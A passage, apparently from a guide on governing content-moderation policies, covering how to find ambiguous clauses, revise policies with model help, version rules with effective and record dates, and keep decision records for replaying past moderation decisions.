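| Conflicting clauses | Apply each clause alone. Do they give opposite outcomes, with no rule on which comes first? | State which one wins |

Suppose an insurer wants patients to try six weeks of physiotherapy before a knee scan, and a doctor requests a scan with notes that don't mention physiotherapy. The insurer would approve the scan if the patient had done the six weeks and might refuse it if she hadn't. The criterion is clear, but the insurer needs to phone the doctor's office to find out whether she met it. If the notes mention "home exercises" instead, the insurer has to decide whether those count as physiotherapy, because the term is ambiguous.

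Lu and colleagues used the missing-facts test to build their cases. They left each underdetermined image-text pair unchanged, added an audience (general or child-oriented) and a purpose (such as medical or educational), and had experts decide each version.

A hard case may call for a fix other than a policy change. Meta reviews enforcement problems every week to consider whether a different outcome would have been better, and it publishes four examples of causes and fixes. If the Community Standards don't cover a type of harmful content, Meta works with outside experts to rewrite them. If the general ban on slurs is sound but the internal list lacks a word, Meta updates the list and trains reviewers. If the technology misreads the combination of an image and its caption, Meta invests in better classifiers. If users can't report messages on Messenger, the product team has to add a reporting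 button.

### One clause with opposite answers

A policy owner can also look for faults in the text before any case exposes them. Cao (2026), in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, did this for τ²-bench, a benchmark that tests whether AI agents follow a company's policy while serving simulated customers. Cao checked whether each clause covers the scenario, deals with the edge cases and combines unambiguously with the other clauses, and whether it relies on unwritten assumptions.

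With AI assistance, Cao found 17 faults in the airline and retail policies from the text alone. Some were gaps, edge cases that a clause didn't cover, or outright conflicts. Others were undefined concepts, or rules that were clear individually but left it unclear whether an agent could apply them in sequence.

The airline policy has an example of a sequence problem, because it doesn't settle whether an agent may upgrade a basic economy ticket and then change the flights. The policy forbids flight changes on basic economy tickets, but it allows cabin upgrades on any ticket and flight changes on tickets that aren't basic economy. Some agents tried the two steps and others refused, and the benchmark counted only one choice as correct in each task. Three models, with four attempts each per task, succeeded in 1 of 12 attempts at one task that depended on this question and in 6 of 12 at another.

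The benchmark's maintainers later revised both tasks by changing the simulated customers' instructions, but they left the clause as it was. They allowed the two-step change in the first task and refused it in the second, so anyone who writes a third task must guess which answer to follow. Cao argues for adding one clarifying sentence to the policy, such as "A passenger who upgrades from basic economy may then change flights", or the opposite. The airline's policy owner would have to choose, because the existing text supports both.

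How much such faults distort the scores is less certain. On the seven airline tasks that Cao considered affected, GPT-5 succeeded 32% of the time, compared with 65% on the rest. The other two models did only about five percentage points worse on the affected tasks. Seven tasks are a small sample, and whether an interpretation was "defensible" was Cao's judgment. A technical limit can sometimes substitute for an amendment. The retail policy had two ambiguities, but neither affected a result because the shop's software blocked the disputed actions.

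### OpenAI's gold-set loop

OpenAI's *Using GPT‑4 for content moderation* (2023) describes a procedure that made model-assisted revision widely accessible. Policy experts write a guideline and label a small gold set of examples. GPT-4 reads the guideline and labels the same examples without seeing the experts' answers. Where the labels differ, the experts ask the model for its reasons, look for an ambiguity in the guideline and clarify it. They repeat the process until they are satisfied with the policy.

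In the pill example, the experts might label "clearing out the cabinet, message me" as a violation, while the model permits it because the caption doesn't mention a sale. The experts could then add to the policy that a caption can count as offering a drug even if it doesn't name a price. Before language models, they would have had to train reviewers on the new wording and wait for enough decisions to see whether it worked.

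OpenAI claimed that the loop shortened the cycle "from months to hours", but its post gives no measurements. The loop also makes it easy to blame the policy text for every discrepancy. The model may have misread a clear sentence, or the expert may have mislabelled the example, so the cause of each discrepancy still has to be checked. If the experts keep rewording the text until the model matches a few dozen examples, the result may fit few cases beyond those examples.

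He and colleagues credit the basic idea to Revolt, a 2017 system that used disagreement among crowd workers to find unclear label definitions. They replaced the crowd workers with language models and then tested how experts should respond.

### What to ask the experts

Their study took place within a project on mathematics tutoring. Two experienced teachers with doctorates were writing a codebook, a set of rules for labelling what a tutor does at each turn, with 29 possible labels plus "none". They produced a first version in January 2026 and a final one in July, after months of weekly discussions. He and colleagues had six models from six companies apply the January version to 6,595 tutor utterances the experts had never seen. They then tried three ways of using the experts' time on the labels and cases where the models disagreed.

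In the first, a model drafted revisions to the codebook and the experts accepted, rejected or edited them. In the second, a model turned the disagreements into general questions, such as how to tell two similar labels apart. The experts answered them without seeing the transcripts, and a model rewrote the codebook from the answers. In the third, the experts labelled 120 disputed utterances without seeing the models' answers and explained each choice, and a model turned the labels and reasons into rules. The six models then applied each codebook to 4,032 utterances that the experts had labelled between January and July.

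| Codebook | Time per expert | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| January version | – | 53.4% |
| Revised by a model alone | none | 53.1% |
| Experts check the model's revisions | 0.9 hours | 52.0–53.7% |
| Experts answer the model's questions | 3.0 hours | 55.2–60.5% |
| Experts label disputed cases and give reasons | 2.8 hours | 64.9% |
| Experts' own July version | months of work | 57.8% |

Checking a model's drafts achieved almost nothing. He and colleagues suggest that a model can notice an unclear boundary but can only guess which side a case belongs on. The draft reads well but may be wrong, and an expert who edits it starts from that guess. A policy owner should therefore be wary of approving model-written amendments, however sensible they look. It seems better to decide the disputed cases and give reasons before letting the model draft.

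The comparison with the July version is not entirely fair. The two experts did the labelling exercise after finishing the whole project and the other two exercises, so they brought months of learning to those 2.8 hours. They also never revisited agreed labels, even when the codebook changed. Some of the reference answers may therefore follow older rules than the July text, which could have lowered the July version's score. The results also come from one project with two experts, and even with the best codebook, the models disagreed with the recorded labels about a third of the time.

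The codebooks were also tested only on models. He and colleagues acknowledge that a codebook that suits a model may be harder for people to use. A review policy has to work for both, or the reviewers' decisions and the model's will increasingly differ.

Some evidence from contract review suggests that clearer wording helps. *PolicyGuard* (Malik, Singh and Azad, 2026) checked five confidentiality agreements against 95 guidelines from a company's negotiation playbook. A model's accuracy was 76.1% with the original guidelines, 82.0% with versions that stated exactly what would break each rule, and 84.4% with both texts together. A model wrote the clearer versions, which seems to conflict with the tutoring result. Perhaps the playbook already implied the answers, while the tutoring codebook left them open. All three scores are still below the 86.5% that a system would have scored by calling every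 clause compliant.

### Measuring whether a revision is clearer

A policy owner who has two drafts may want to know which is less ambiguous. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (Dong, Thorburn and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring ambiguity by how much people disagree when they apply the text to concrete cases. Asking a model to rate the drafts may miss this disagreement, because people can read a sentence differently even when it sounds precise.

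Each person says whether the policy permits a case and whether it prohibits it. Someone who answers "yes" to the first question and "no" to the second gets a 1, someone who answers "no" and then "yes" gets a 0, and someone who gives the same answer to both gets 0.5. If x is the average of these values over all the people, the disagreement on that case is 4x(1 − x). The policy's score is the average disagreement over all the cases.

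Suppose ten reviewers judge a post. If nine think the policy permits it and one thinks the policy prohibits it, x is 0.9 and the disagreement score is 0.36. The score is 1 if they split evenly, or if all ten say the policy neither permits nor prohibits the post. Dong and colleagues mathematically separate the score into differences between reviewers and indecision within each reviewer. This helps with triage, since ten undecided reviewers suggest a gap in the policy, while two groups with firm but opposing views suggest an ambiguous term or a conflict. But the score can't distinguish ambiguity from error, because a reviewer who misreads a clear rule also raises it.

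Surveying people about every draft is expensive, so Dong and colleagues also simulated the readers with a language model. They compared the results with answers from real people for 20 invented university speech policies, with 30 people per policy. The simulated and human rankings of the policies by ambiguity had a correlation of 0.48, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. That correlation is moderate and comes from a single topic, but directly asking a model to rate ambiguity did much worse. The developers of the moderation model CoPE use another approach, rewording the policy to see which decisions change.

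The scores are meaningful only as comparisons. When the same people judge the same cases under two drafts, the scores can show which draft leads to less disagreement, and that is usually what a policy owner needs to know.

### An insulin post, from escalation to amendment

Suppose a user posts a photo of sealed insulin pens with the caption "switched brands, free to anyone who needs them, message me". A reviewer escalates the post because the user isn't asking for money. Six language models split 3–3 on it.

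The triage team looks for missing facts first, but nobody can see what happens in private messages, and nothing else in the user's profile would change the answer. Two policy specialists then read the post separately, and both find it arguable, so the problem isn't a reviewer's mistake. The team finds that the problem is an ambiguous term. The published rule bans *selling* prescription drugs, while the guidance treats a drug photo as an *offer* if the caption invites contact, without specifying whether that means an offer to sell or an offer to supply. The post stays up under the first meaning and comes down under the second.

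One of the specialists leaves the post up for now, because users should be able to rely on the published rule, and she records that reason. She can't settle the general question, because banning gifts as well as sales would be a new ban, and under the charter described earlier only the committee can propose one to senior management.

The committee hears from pharmacists, who worry about insulin that has been stored too warm, and from patients who share it because some of them can't afford their own. The committee could reasonably allow or prohibit this sharing. It decides to change the published rule to "Do not sell, trade or give away prescription drugs". Under the draft guidance, a drug photo counts as an offer if the caption invites contact, whether or not the user wants money.

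Before adopting the draft, the staff try it on similar posts. One is from a woman who shows her new tablets and writes "message me if you're on these too". She wants company, but her post would come down under both the draft and the old guidance. So they change the test: "Treat the photo as an offer if the user proposes to hand over the drug. An invitation to make contact is not enough on its own." The original pill-bottle post still breaks the rule, because "clearing out the cabinet" is a proposal to hand over the bottles. Ten reviewers who had split 5–5 on the insulin post now split 9–1, and their disagreement score falls from 1 to 0.36.

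Reviewers then receive the new wording with all three posts as examples, and an engineer and a policy specialist change the prompt to match. The three posts and the reasons go into the gold set. Similar posts that reviewers had put on hold go back to the queue. The user published the insulin post before the new ban existed, so whether the ban applies to it depends on which version of the policy governs that case.

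### When to record a precedent instead

The committee could have decided the insulin post without changing the rule. Its decision, with the facts and the reasons, would then have been a precedent for later cases.

A precedent is better than an amendment when the case is rare, when the outcome depends on an unusual combination of facts, or when the owner doesn't yet know where to draw the line. An amendment has to use general words, which often affect ordinary cases even when they were written for one strange case. If a museum posts a photo of a Victorian opium bottle and invites visitors to get in touch, a short note explaining why the post may stay up is safer than an exception for "historical drugs", which sellers would soon find and use.

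Amending the policy is better than relying on precedent when the same question keeps coming back, or when users need to know the answer before they post. Busy reviewers won't search an archive of precedents. Models can retrieve precedents along with the policy text, but users can't see those precedents. Precedents can also accumulate into a second, unpublished policy, much as Meta's internal exceptions on gender-based exclusion did before 2025. A precedent that reviewers must follow is already part of the review policy, so someone with authority should approve it. If two precedents conflict, as the airline answers did, the question should go to the policy owner.

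Some owners prefer to keep a clause vague, which lets it adapt to situations nobody foresaw. But when Dong and colleagues used simulated readers to score the ambiguity of people's proposals in public consultations from Taiwan and Austria, more ambiguous proposals did not reliably win more support across opposing groups. The proposals were online statements, not formal policies, but the finding gives a committee little reason to rely on the common assumption that vague wording makes a rule easier to agree on.

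### Cases on which everyone is wrong

All five detection signals depend on doubt, disagreement or complaint. If every reviewer leaves up drug-sale posts that don't list a price, and the models were trained on their decisions, then the models classify the posts with high confidence, nobody escalates them, and the sellers have no reason to appeal.

Grossman and Cormack did not examine documents on which the reviewers and the research teams agreed, so their low estimate of arguable documents may be an undercount. The tutoring study by He and colleagues shows more directly that agreement does not guarantee a correct label. The models were scored from 0 to 1 on how well they matched the experts. With the January codebook, they scored only 0.66 on the labels that caused them the least disagreement and 0.30 on the most disputed labels, so disagreement is still a good guide to where errors are most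 frequent.

Disagreements between reviewers and models don't reliably show where most of the errors are. Suppose reviewers and models agree on 9,500 of 10,000 drug posts and disagree on 500. If half the disputed decisions are wrong, they account for 250 errors. An error rate of only 4% among the undisputed decisions would add another 380.

A platform therefore has to send a random sample of undisputed cases through the same process. When Lu and colleagues built their benchmark, they asked two models to judge each case twice and sent every case without a unanimous result to experts. They also had experts audit 300 randomly chosen unanimous cases for shared mistakes. In the example above, a sample of 300 would contain about 12 errors. If experts instead found none, the platform could be about 95% confident that the true error rate was below 1%.

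The people who check the sample should work from the policy text without seeing the earlier decisions. They also shouldn't come from the team whose decisions they are checking, because reviewers who share that team's habit of looking for a price would approve 12 obvious drug offers that don't mention one.

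## Policy versions, effective dates and the version that governs a case

If a user offers spare insulin in a post and the platform later bans such gifts, the user can fairly ask which rule applies to the post. The *policy in force* for a case is the version of the review policy that governed it, even if the policy has since changed. To find that version, a platform has to know what its rules were on any given day and decide which day's rules apply.

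### What needs a version number

Dating the published rules helps, but several other things can change a case's outcome while the published page stays the same.

| Item | A change that leaves the published rule untouched |
|---|---|
| Internal guidance | Reviewers stop treating "message me" as an offer on its own |
| Supporting lists | Staff add a new painkiller to the list of prescription drugs |
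| Precedents | A specialist's note lets museums show antique opium bottles |
| Prompt | An engineer shortens the text and drops an exception |
| Thresholds | The removal score falls from 0.95 to 0.75 |
| Model | A vendor's update gives the same posts different scores |
| Gold set | Experts relabel old examples, so the same model's accuracy falls |

The lists a policy relies on are easy to forget. TSPA's *Policy Development* gives the example of a platform that bans terrorist groups and uses a government's list to identify them. When the government adds a group to the list, the platform's ban covers that group too, even though nobody at the platform has edited the policy.

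Precedents and gold-set labels should also be marked with the policy version they interpret, because one that was right under version 6 may be wrong under version 7.

### One identifier for the combination

If a different team keeps the log for each item, anyone who wants to know which versions applied to a post on 3 March has to search all the logs and hope that they agree on when each change went live. That person may also miss a mismatch. For example, a prompt written for the old guidance might run for an afternoon after the new guidance takes effect, and each log would still look correct on its own.

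It is safer to list the exact version of every item, treat the list as one release, and stamp the release's identifier on every decision. *VeriWeave Govern* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026) describes software that does something similar when it decides whether a company's AI agents may carry out the actions they propose. Each response includes a hash of the policy set, a short code calculated from the contents. Changing a single comma produces a different code, so nobody can edit a rule and keep the old identifier. A moderation platform would have to include its prompt, thresholds, model and lists in the calculation as well. The gold set doesn't decide cases, but the release should name it because somebody approved the release based on scores against it.

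A hash covers only what the platform holds, so the identifier stays the same when a vendor changes a model without changing its name, even though the decisions change.

The platform still needs ordinary version numbers for the policy itself. "Release 112" identifies what the system used, while "policy version 7" identifies the rules it should have followed. Someone hearing an appeal usually needs the old rules but has no reason to bring back the old model and its mistakes.

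### Two dates for every version

Fowler (2005), in *Temporal Patterns*, a guide for programmers, introduces the dating problem with a payroll. A company pays an employee $100 a day and runs its payroll on 25 February. On 15 March it learns that his rate rose to $211 a day on 15 February. The company now knows that his rate on 25 February was $211, but it wrote the cheque believing that it was $100. The tax authorities might need to know what rate the company believed was correct when it paid him.

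Fowler calls the time when something was true *actual time* and the time when the organisation knew about it *record time*. Other writers call them *valid time* and *transaction time*, and a record that keeps both is *bitemporal*. For a review policy, actual time is the *effective date*, from which a version governs cases, and record time is the date somebody entered the version in the system.

An organisation may enter a past or future effective date, but the record date must be the day of entry. Fowler says that only fraud would require a backdated record date.

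Future effective dates matter as much as past ones. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues wrote test cases from EU and Austrian law as it stood on 17 August 2026. Some provisions of the AI Act had already been published by then but would not apply until 2 December 2027. A system that stored only one date per rule would either omit these provisions or enforce them more than a year early.

Brown (2026), in *Quipu*, points out that conventional bitemporal databases keep both dates for their data but store only the latest version of their validation rules. An organisation can therefore use one to look up what it knew on 3 March, but not which rules were in force that day.

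### An inhaler post under three versions

Suppose a user posts a photo of an unopened asthma inhaler on 28 February with the caption "spare, free to whoever needs it". Another user reports it the same day, which makes this the date of submission. A reviewer removes the post on 3 March, and the user appeals on 20 March. Meanwhile, the platform has been changing its rule on drugs:

| Version | Rule | Effective | Recorded |
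|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Bans sales, allows gifts | 1 September | 28 August |
| 7 | Bans sales and gifts | 1 March | 24 February |
| 7, corrected | Bans sales and gifts, but allows gifts of inhalers | 1 March | 10 March |
| 8 | Bans sales and gifts, including inhalers | 15 March | 12 March |

The committee had approved the inhaler exception in February, but the person who entered version 7 left it out. Somebody noticed the omission on 10 March and backdated the correction to 1 March. The committee then withdrew the exception in version 8, after pharmacists warned that people were giving away expired inhalers.

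A lookup in this table needs two dates. It finds the rule for the first date, using only rows recorded on or before the second. From those rows, it selects the one with the latest effective date on or before the first date. If two rows share that effective date, it selects the one recorded last.

| Governing date | Version | Inhaler post |
|---|---|---|
| Submission, 28 February | 6 | Stays up |
| Decision, 3 March, from the record as it stood that day | 7 | Comes down |
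| Decision, 3 March, from the record as it stands now | 7, corrected | Stays up |
| Appeal, 20 March | 8 | Comes down |

The effective date should include a time and a time zone. If version 7 takes effect at midnight London time at the end of 28 February, it applies to a post made in California at 11 p.m. local time that day.

The reviewer could not have known about the exception on 3 March, because nobody entered it until a week later. If the date of decision governs, she correctly applied the rules she had, but the removal was still wrong, and the user should get the post back. If the platform overwrote version 7 with the corrected text, it would blame the reviewer for someone else's typing error, and if it kept only the original text, it would tell the user that the removal was correct.

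Health insurers have the same problem with facts about patients. TDAN's *Temporal Versioning* describes a claims system that could reject a claim for birth control pills because somebody had recorded the patient as male. The insurer had to backdate the correction but also keep the wrong entry to explain the rejection.

A backdated correction, however, should only restore text that the policy owner had approved by the effective date, and the committee's minutes should show this. Otherwise, a platform could remove a post first and write the rule afterwards. If the committee first thought of the inhaler exception on 10 March, the exception belongs in a new version, though the committee could still decide openly to apply it to older posts.

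### Submission, decision or appeal

The main argument for applying the policy in force on the date of submission is that people can only follow rules that exist when they act. Using that date also keeps the length of the queue from affecting outcomes. If the date of decision governs, two users who make the same offer on 28 February get different outcomes when a reviewer reaches one post that evening and the other on 3 March, after the policy has changed.

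Insurers sometimes go by a date even earlier than submission. The claims system in the TDAN article applied the patient's plan as it stood on the date of treatment, which could be a year before the claim arrived. A prior authorisation request comes before the treatment, so the date of the request is probably the nearest equivalent.

The drawback is that several versions are in use at once. A moderator who works from memory and has a few seconds per post can't be expected to apply version 6 to one post and version 7 to the next. Software can select the right text for a model or show it on the reviewer's screen, but only if the platform has stored the versions properly.

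A stronger objection on a platform is that people keep reading a post after publication, so an offer of spoiled medicine posted in February is just as dangerous in April as one posted in March. It makes sense to separate removal from punishment here.

The current version can determine whether the post stays up, while the version in force when the user posted determines whether the account gets a strike, a recorded violation that can lead to further penalties. Under that rule, the inhaler offer would be removed on 20 March, but its author would not get a strike.

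Judging a case by the policy version in force on the date of appeal is the hardest choice to defend. A user could lose an appeal against a wrongful removal just because the platform tightened the rule after the removal. This choice also makes appeals less useful as evidence about errors, since a reversal under a milder version doesn't mean the reviewer was wrong. Whoever hears the appeal should record separately whether the removal was right under the governing version and whether the current version allows the post.

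### When the new rule is more lenient

Criminal law treats stricter and milder changes differently. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which the Oversight Board uses as a standard for Meta, forbids punishing people for acts that were not offences when they committed them, and gives offenders the benefit if the law later sets a lighter penalty. A platform isn't a court, but the same reasoning applies to strikes and suspensions. Once the policy owner has decided that an act deserves no penalty, there is little reason to continue one already imposed.

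Whether to reopen old cases depends largely on why the owner relaxed the rule. If the old rule was a mistake, the people it caught have a good claim to have their cases reopened. If circumstances changed, the old decisions may have been right. For example, a platform might ban the resale of face masks during a shortage and lift the ban once shops have restocked. Someone who broke the ban during the shortage still did the harm it was meant to prevent.

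Rereading old cases now takes fairly little work. Suppose a platform drops a ban under which it removed 50,000 posts. If a model rereads them all and marks 5,000 as doubtful, a person who spends a minute on each needs about 83 hours, or two working weeks. But the platform may have deleted some of the posts, and restoring a post from last spring that offered an inhaler helps nobody. Policy owners may also hesitate to relax a rule if every relaxation reopens thousands of cases.

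A reasonable compromise is to lift penalties that are still in force and reconsider posts only when their authors ask. Insurers have less excuse for waiting for a request, because a patient whose scan they refused may still need it.

### Meta's unpublished rule on Syria

The Oversight Board's *Posts Sharing Speeches in Syrian Conflict* (2025) concerns two Facebook posts from the last days of the Assad regime, when Hayat Tahrir al-Sham (HTS), an armed group on Meta's list of dangerous organisations, was leading the offensive that overthrew it. On 28 November 2024 a user posted a video of a speech by an HTS commander. On 7 December a page posted a picture of the group's leader, Ahmed al-Sharaa, with words from his speech that day. Meta removed both posts within minutes for passing on a listed group's communications and put a severe strike on each user's account.

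Al-Sharaa became Syria's interim president early in 2025. On 25 February Meta told its reviewers to allow posts that shared his official communications as president. On 20 May it widened the guidance to allow references to him, including positive ones. Meta published neither change, and the public learned of the guidance only when the Board announced the two cases. That October, the Board found that enforcing this unpublished policy failed the test of *legality*, which requires rules to be clear and accessible to the people they bind.

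Before the Board's announcement, no entry in Meta's public change log disclosed either change. The log could have recorded every change to the published standard and still not have described the policy in force.

The published standard also named only three kinds of permitted discussion of listed groups, while the internal guidance had twelve. Meta also keeps its list of dangerous organisations private. Users couldn't work out HTS's status with Meta from the American list of foreign terrorist organisations, because the United States removed the group in July 2025 and Meta was still considering whether to do the same in October.

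The guidance was more lenient than the published rule, so it gave Meta no new reason to remove a post. But people who obeyed the published rule had reason not to share their president's statements, while others could share them freely. Meta also described the guidance as "time-bound". If it ended without public notice, as it had begun, a user who copied what others were posting could get a strike.

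Meta told the Board that the February guidance would not have covered the picture of al-Sharaa, because he wasn't yet president when the user posted it. This seems right, since Meta had relaxed the rule in response to his new office. The Board didn't rely on the guidance. It agreed that both posts broke the published rules, but a majority wanted them restored as newsworthy, because civilians needed information about the offensive and the regime was suppressing it. A minority would have kept the posts down because they relayed orders to kill.

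The majority weighed the risk of harm using only what Meta could reasonably have known when it first reviewed the posts, even though the outcome of the offensive was known by the time it ruled. The same approach would protect the reviewer in the inhaler case.

### What a public change log can show

Facebook published its internal enforcement guidelines in 2018. In *Publishing Our Internal Enforcement Guidelines and Expanding Our Appeals Process*, Bickert wrote that the public standards now "closely mirror" the internal ones and promised a searchable archive of changes. Soon afterwards, in *Community Rules as Documents*, Summers (2018) complained that there was still no change log. The page also loaded its sections in a way that kept the Internet Archive from saving a usable copy. He preferred the practice of GitHub, a site where programmers share code. GitHub keeps its policies in the same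 system as the code, so anyone can see what changed, when, and who changed it.

Meta has since added a change log, but the Syria decision shows that the public and internal texts no longer match as closely as Bickert said they did. TSPA explains that companies keep guidance private because people use the details to get around the rules, guidance changes often, and teams sometimes launch a provisional policy to test it before adopting it. Lawyers also worry about lawsuits. The risk of evasion is the most persuasive reason, because a drug seller who knows what reviewers look for can leave it out.

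These reasons mostly concern the wording, so a platform could still announce that a change had happened. An entry might read "25 February: guidance on statements by Syria's president changed, text withheld for now". The platform could publish the hash of the new guidance with the entry. When it later released the text, outsiders could calculate the hash and confirm that nobody had rewritten the guidance in between, but not whether reviewers had followed it.

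### What EU law requires

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the EU's main law on how online platforms moderate content. Article 14, in the text published by the Council of the European Union, requires platforms to state any restrictions on what users post in their terms and conditions. The terms must cover the policies, procedures and tools that platforms use for moderation, including algorithms and human review. Platforms must also inform users of "any significant change" to the terms.

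The article doesn't define "significant", set a notice period or require an archive of old versions. According to Freshfields' *DSA decoded #7* (2025), a law firm's commentary, the Act's recitals suggest that a change is significant if it could materially alter users' rights and obligations or affect their use of the service. A new ban on giving away medicine would surely qualify. A lower removal threshold is a harder case because it affects many users but doesn't change the rules they have to follow. Inside Privacy's *Digital Services Act's Impact on Terms of Service* describes the duty as lighter than the corresponding one in the EU's Consumer Rights Directive.

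It is debatable whether internal guidance counts as part of the terms. Freshfields quotes the Act's definition, which covers all clauses that govern the contract between platform and user, "irrespective of their name or form". A secret rule that restricts posts is hard to reconcile with Article 14. Guidance like Meta's on Syria is less clear-cut because it lifted a restriction, though it was still a policy Meta used for moderation. The question affects European users because Meta described that guidance as global.

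Two other articles affect which versions a platform has to keep. Under Article 17, a platform that removes a post for breaking its terms must tell the user which term it relied on and why the post broke it. The article doesn't require a version number, but without one the user may look up the term and find wording that didn't exist on the day of the decision. Article 20 gives users at least six months to complain, so the author of the inhaler post could complain about the March removal in August, when the platform might be on version 12.

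Article 20 requires the platform to reverse its decision if the complaint shows that the post is compatible with "its terms and conditions". It doesn't specify whether that means the terms on the day of the post, the decision or the complaint. A platform should therefore state in its terms which of the three applies. It also needs to keep version 7, with its correction and both dates, for at least as long as anyone can still complain about a decision made under it.

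## Decision records and the replay of past decisions

With an archive of old policies, a platform can find the rule that governed a post in March. To check the decision on that post, it also needs the *decision record*, which contains the facts the reviewer had, the versions of the policy and the model, and the reasons for the decision. To *replay* the decision, somebody decides the case again from that record, under the same policy version.

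Reviewers can rarely assess a past decision from its outcome alone. After the airline Air Berlin went bankrupt, its competitor Lufthansa's pricing algorithm raised fares by up to 30%, and the German competition authority investigated. Lufthansa cleared itself partly by showing that customers were quickly booking the cheaper seats, leaving only the more expensive ones. Nobody could have checked that from a list of ticket prices. *Contestable Black Boxes* (Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues, 2020) uses the case to argue that anyone who examines a contested decision needs its inputs, the state of the world at the time and the version of the system that made it.

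### A record for the pill-bottle post

Suppose a user publishes the pill-bottle post on 2 March, the day after the platform's ban on giving away drugs takes effect. The model scores it 0.80 and sends it to a reviewer, who leaves it up because it doesn't mention a price. Three days later a specialist removes it.

| Field | Entry for the pill post | Audit question that needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Case as shown | Photo, caption and account details as they appeared on the reviewer's screen | Did the reviewer have the facts she needed? |
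| Times | Published 2 March, 18:40 UTC; reported 19:05; decided 3 March, 09:12 | Which policy version governed the case? |
| Policy version | Version 7, with its guidance, lists and precedents | Did the decision follow the rules in force? |
| Model version and threshold | Release 112; automatic removal from 0.95 | Did a technical change alter the outcome? |
| Prompt | The full text sent to the model | Did the model receive the rule that the committee approved? |
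| Model output | 0.80 for "drug sale" | Did the model make the mistake, or did a person? |
| Output shown to the reviewer | No | Did she reach her view independently? |
| Clause and reason | Drug rule; "no offer, no price" | Did she apply the policy or a habit? |
| Decision and decider | Left up by reviewer 4471 | What did the platform do, and who answers for it? |
| Override | Removed 6 March by a specialist, because the caption proposes to hand over the bottles | Who changed the outcome, and on what ground? |

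The first field needs a copy of the post rather than a link, because the user can later edit the caption or delete the photo. If the reviewer read a machine translation, the record needs that too, since a translation error may explain her decision.

Whether a reviewer saw the model's output matters most when she agrees with it. If reviewers agree with the model on 95% of posts when they can see its score and on 80% when they can't, the records need to separate the two kinds of decision. Otherwise the higher figure looks like evidence that the model is accurate, when reviewers may be following the score. The comparison is fair only if the platform chooses at random when to hide the score.

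Storing the model's score and the threshold separately is also useful, because an auditor can then see, without rerunning the model, that a threshold of 0.75 would have removed the pill post automatically. Chandrasekaran (2026) recommends this for his company's decision model in *Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering*. But his record identifies the input without containing it, so a full replay would depend on another system having kept the post.

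*ClinGuard* (Wu, Nagori and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example with more fields. It describes software that checks actions proposed by an AI assistant in a hospital, such as sending a patient's referral to a nursing facility. In the example record, the software returns a referral for revision because a mandatory screening form is missing. The record lists each rule the software applied, with its version and result. It also lists two facilities the assistant considered and the reason for rejecting each: nobody had verified that the first could provide the necessary care, and the second was outside the insurer's network. Moderators could use a similar field for rejected options when they choose between removing a post, labelling it and restricting it to adults.

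The same record stores the database queries that fetched the patient's data, but only a hash of the data itself. One query asks for the latest creatinine result, a measure of kidney function. Running it again next month may return a newer result. The hash would reveal the difference but couldn't restore the old value, so the hospital also has to keep a snapshot of the data. ClinGuard is a proof of concept tested on retrospective and synthetic patient data, not in live care.

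### When a missing field makes a rule uncheckable

Leaving out one field can make a rule impossible to check, however many decisions an organisation logs. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proves this for rules that a machine can check, such as "this tool requires prior approval". The paper studies AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to take actions such as sending emails. If a field needed to check a rule is missing from every entry that could have supplied it, the result is "undecidable" rather than "comply" or "violate".

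Nian and colleagues admit that this is not a deep result, and it follows almost directly from their definitions. But engineers can easily overlook it when they design a log. If a Medicare Advantage insurer's records omit who reviewed each medical denial, no number of records will show whether qualified professionals reviewed the denials, as the rules require. Adding the reviewer's identity to the log later would help only with denials made after that.

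Blank fields are also ambiguous. An empty override field may mean that nobody overrode the reviewer, or that a specialist changed the outcome through a tool that doesn't write to the log. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of coverage can't distinguish a step that never happened from one that nobody recorded. A platform can avoid part of the problem by making its software write "none" when a case closes without an override.

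The proof doesn't extend to rules that call for judgment. For example, no set of fields guarantees an answer to whether "clearing out the cabinet" is a proposal to hand over a drug. The paper's practical evidence comes from tools its authors built, and the authors haven't yet done a complete audit of a working system. One of those tools checks and records each action before it runs, with a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, so the need for speed doesn't seem to justify keeping thin records.

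### Comparing decision records with ordinary logs

Chernov (2026), in *Brain API*, tried to measure how much a fuller record adds. His software chooses among several ways of carrying out a request and stores a "decision artifact", which includes the options it rejected and the reasons for rejecting them. He compared these artifacts with the log of an admission controller, a program that accepts or rejects one proposed change to a computer system at a time. The comparison applied six audit questions to ten decisions.

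An auditor could answer all six questions from the artifacts but only two from the log: whether the system admitted the request and why it rejected a proposal. The log didn't show which option the system used, what else it considered or whether a permitted alternative existed, and the auditor couldn't derive the decision again from it.

Chernov re-derived all ten choices from the artifacts by taking the recorded policy results as given and checking that the system had picked the highest-ranked option that passed. The check would therefore have succeeded even if a rule had wrongly passed an option.

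He also wrote both the software and the questions, and some of the questions concern alternatives that an admission controller never receives. His prototype stored no context, and policy versions appeared only in its error messages. It still scored six out of six, because none of the questions was about whether the policy version was the right one. An organisation would do better to write down the questions it expects from users, courts and regulators before it designs its record.

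Brown tested the related mistake of assuming that a log is sufficient because it exists. He took records from Quipu, his database for facts written by AI agents, and deleted some of their contents. In 56 of 64 test cases, the remaining evidence was insufficient. Checkers that only looked for the presence of a log accepted all 64, while one that read the contents made no errors. Brown designed both the deletions and the checker that read the contents, so its perfect score is not very surprising. But the test also showed that Quipu had not been keeping the identity of a writer whose data it refused. Brown has since added this to the records.

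### Replay step by step

If the platform goes by the date of posting, an auditor could replay the pill post like this:

1. She recalculates the record's hash and compares it with the stored one, to check that nobody has altered the record.
2. She looks up the policy version for 2 March. She does this twice, in the policy archive as it stood on the day of the decision and as it stands now, in case somebody has since backdated a correction.
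3. She rebuilds the input from the record and release 112. She leaves out anything that happened later, including the specialist's override.
4. She runs the recorded model on that input several times and applies the recorded threshold.
5. She asks somebody who hasn't seen the first decision to judge the post under version 7, since a person made the original decision.
6. She compares each result with the record and looks for the first difference.

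Here the model again scores the post at about 0.80 and the system again sends it to a person. The new reader removes it. The first reviewer's reason depends on a price, which version 7 doesn't require, so the auditor traces the error to that reviewer. If the model had scored 0.97 this time, the auditor would instead have looked for an unrecorded change to the prompt or the model.

She could skip the fourth step if she only wanted to know whether the post should have stayed up. She needs the old model if she wants to explain how the case reached a reviewer or find out whether the same fault affected other posts.

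### Quipu's approvals and denials

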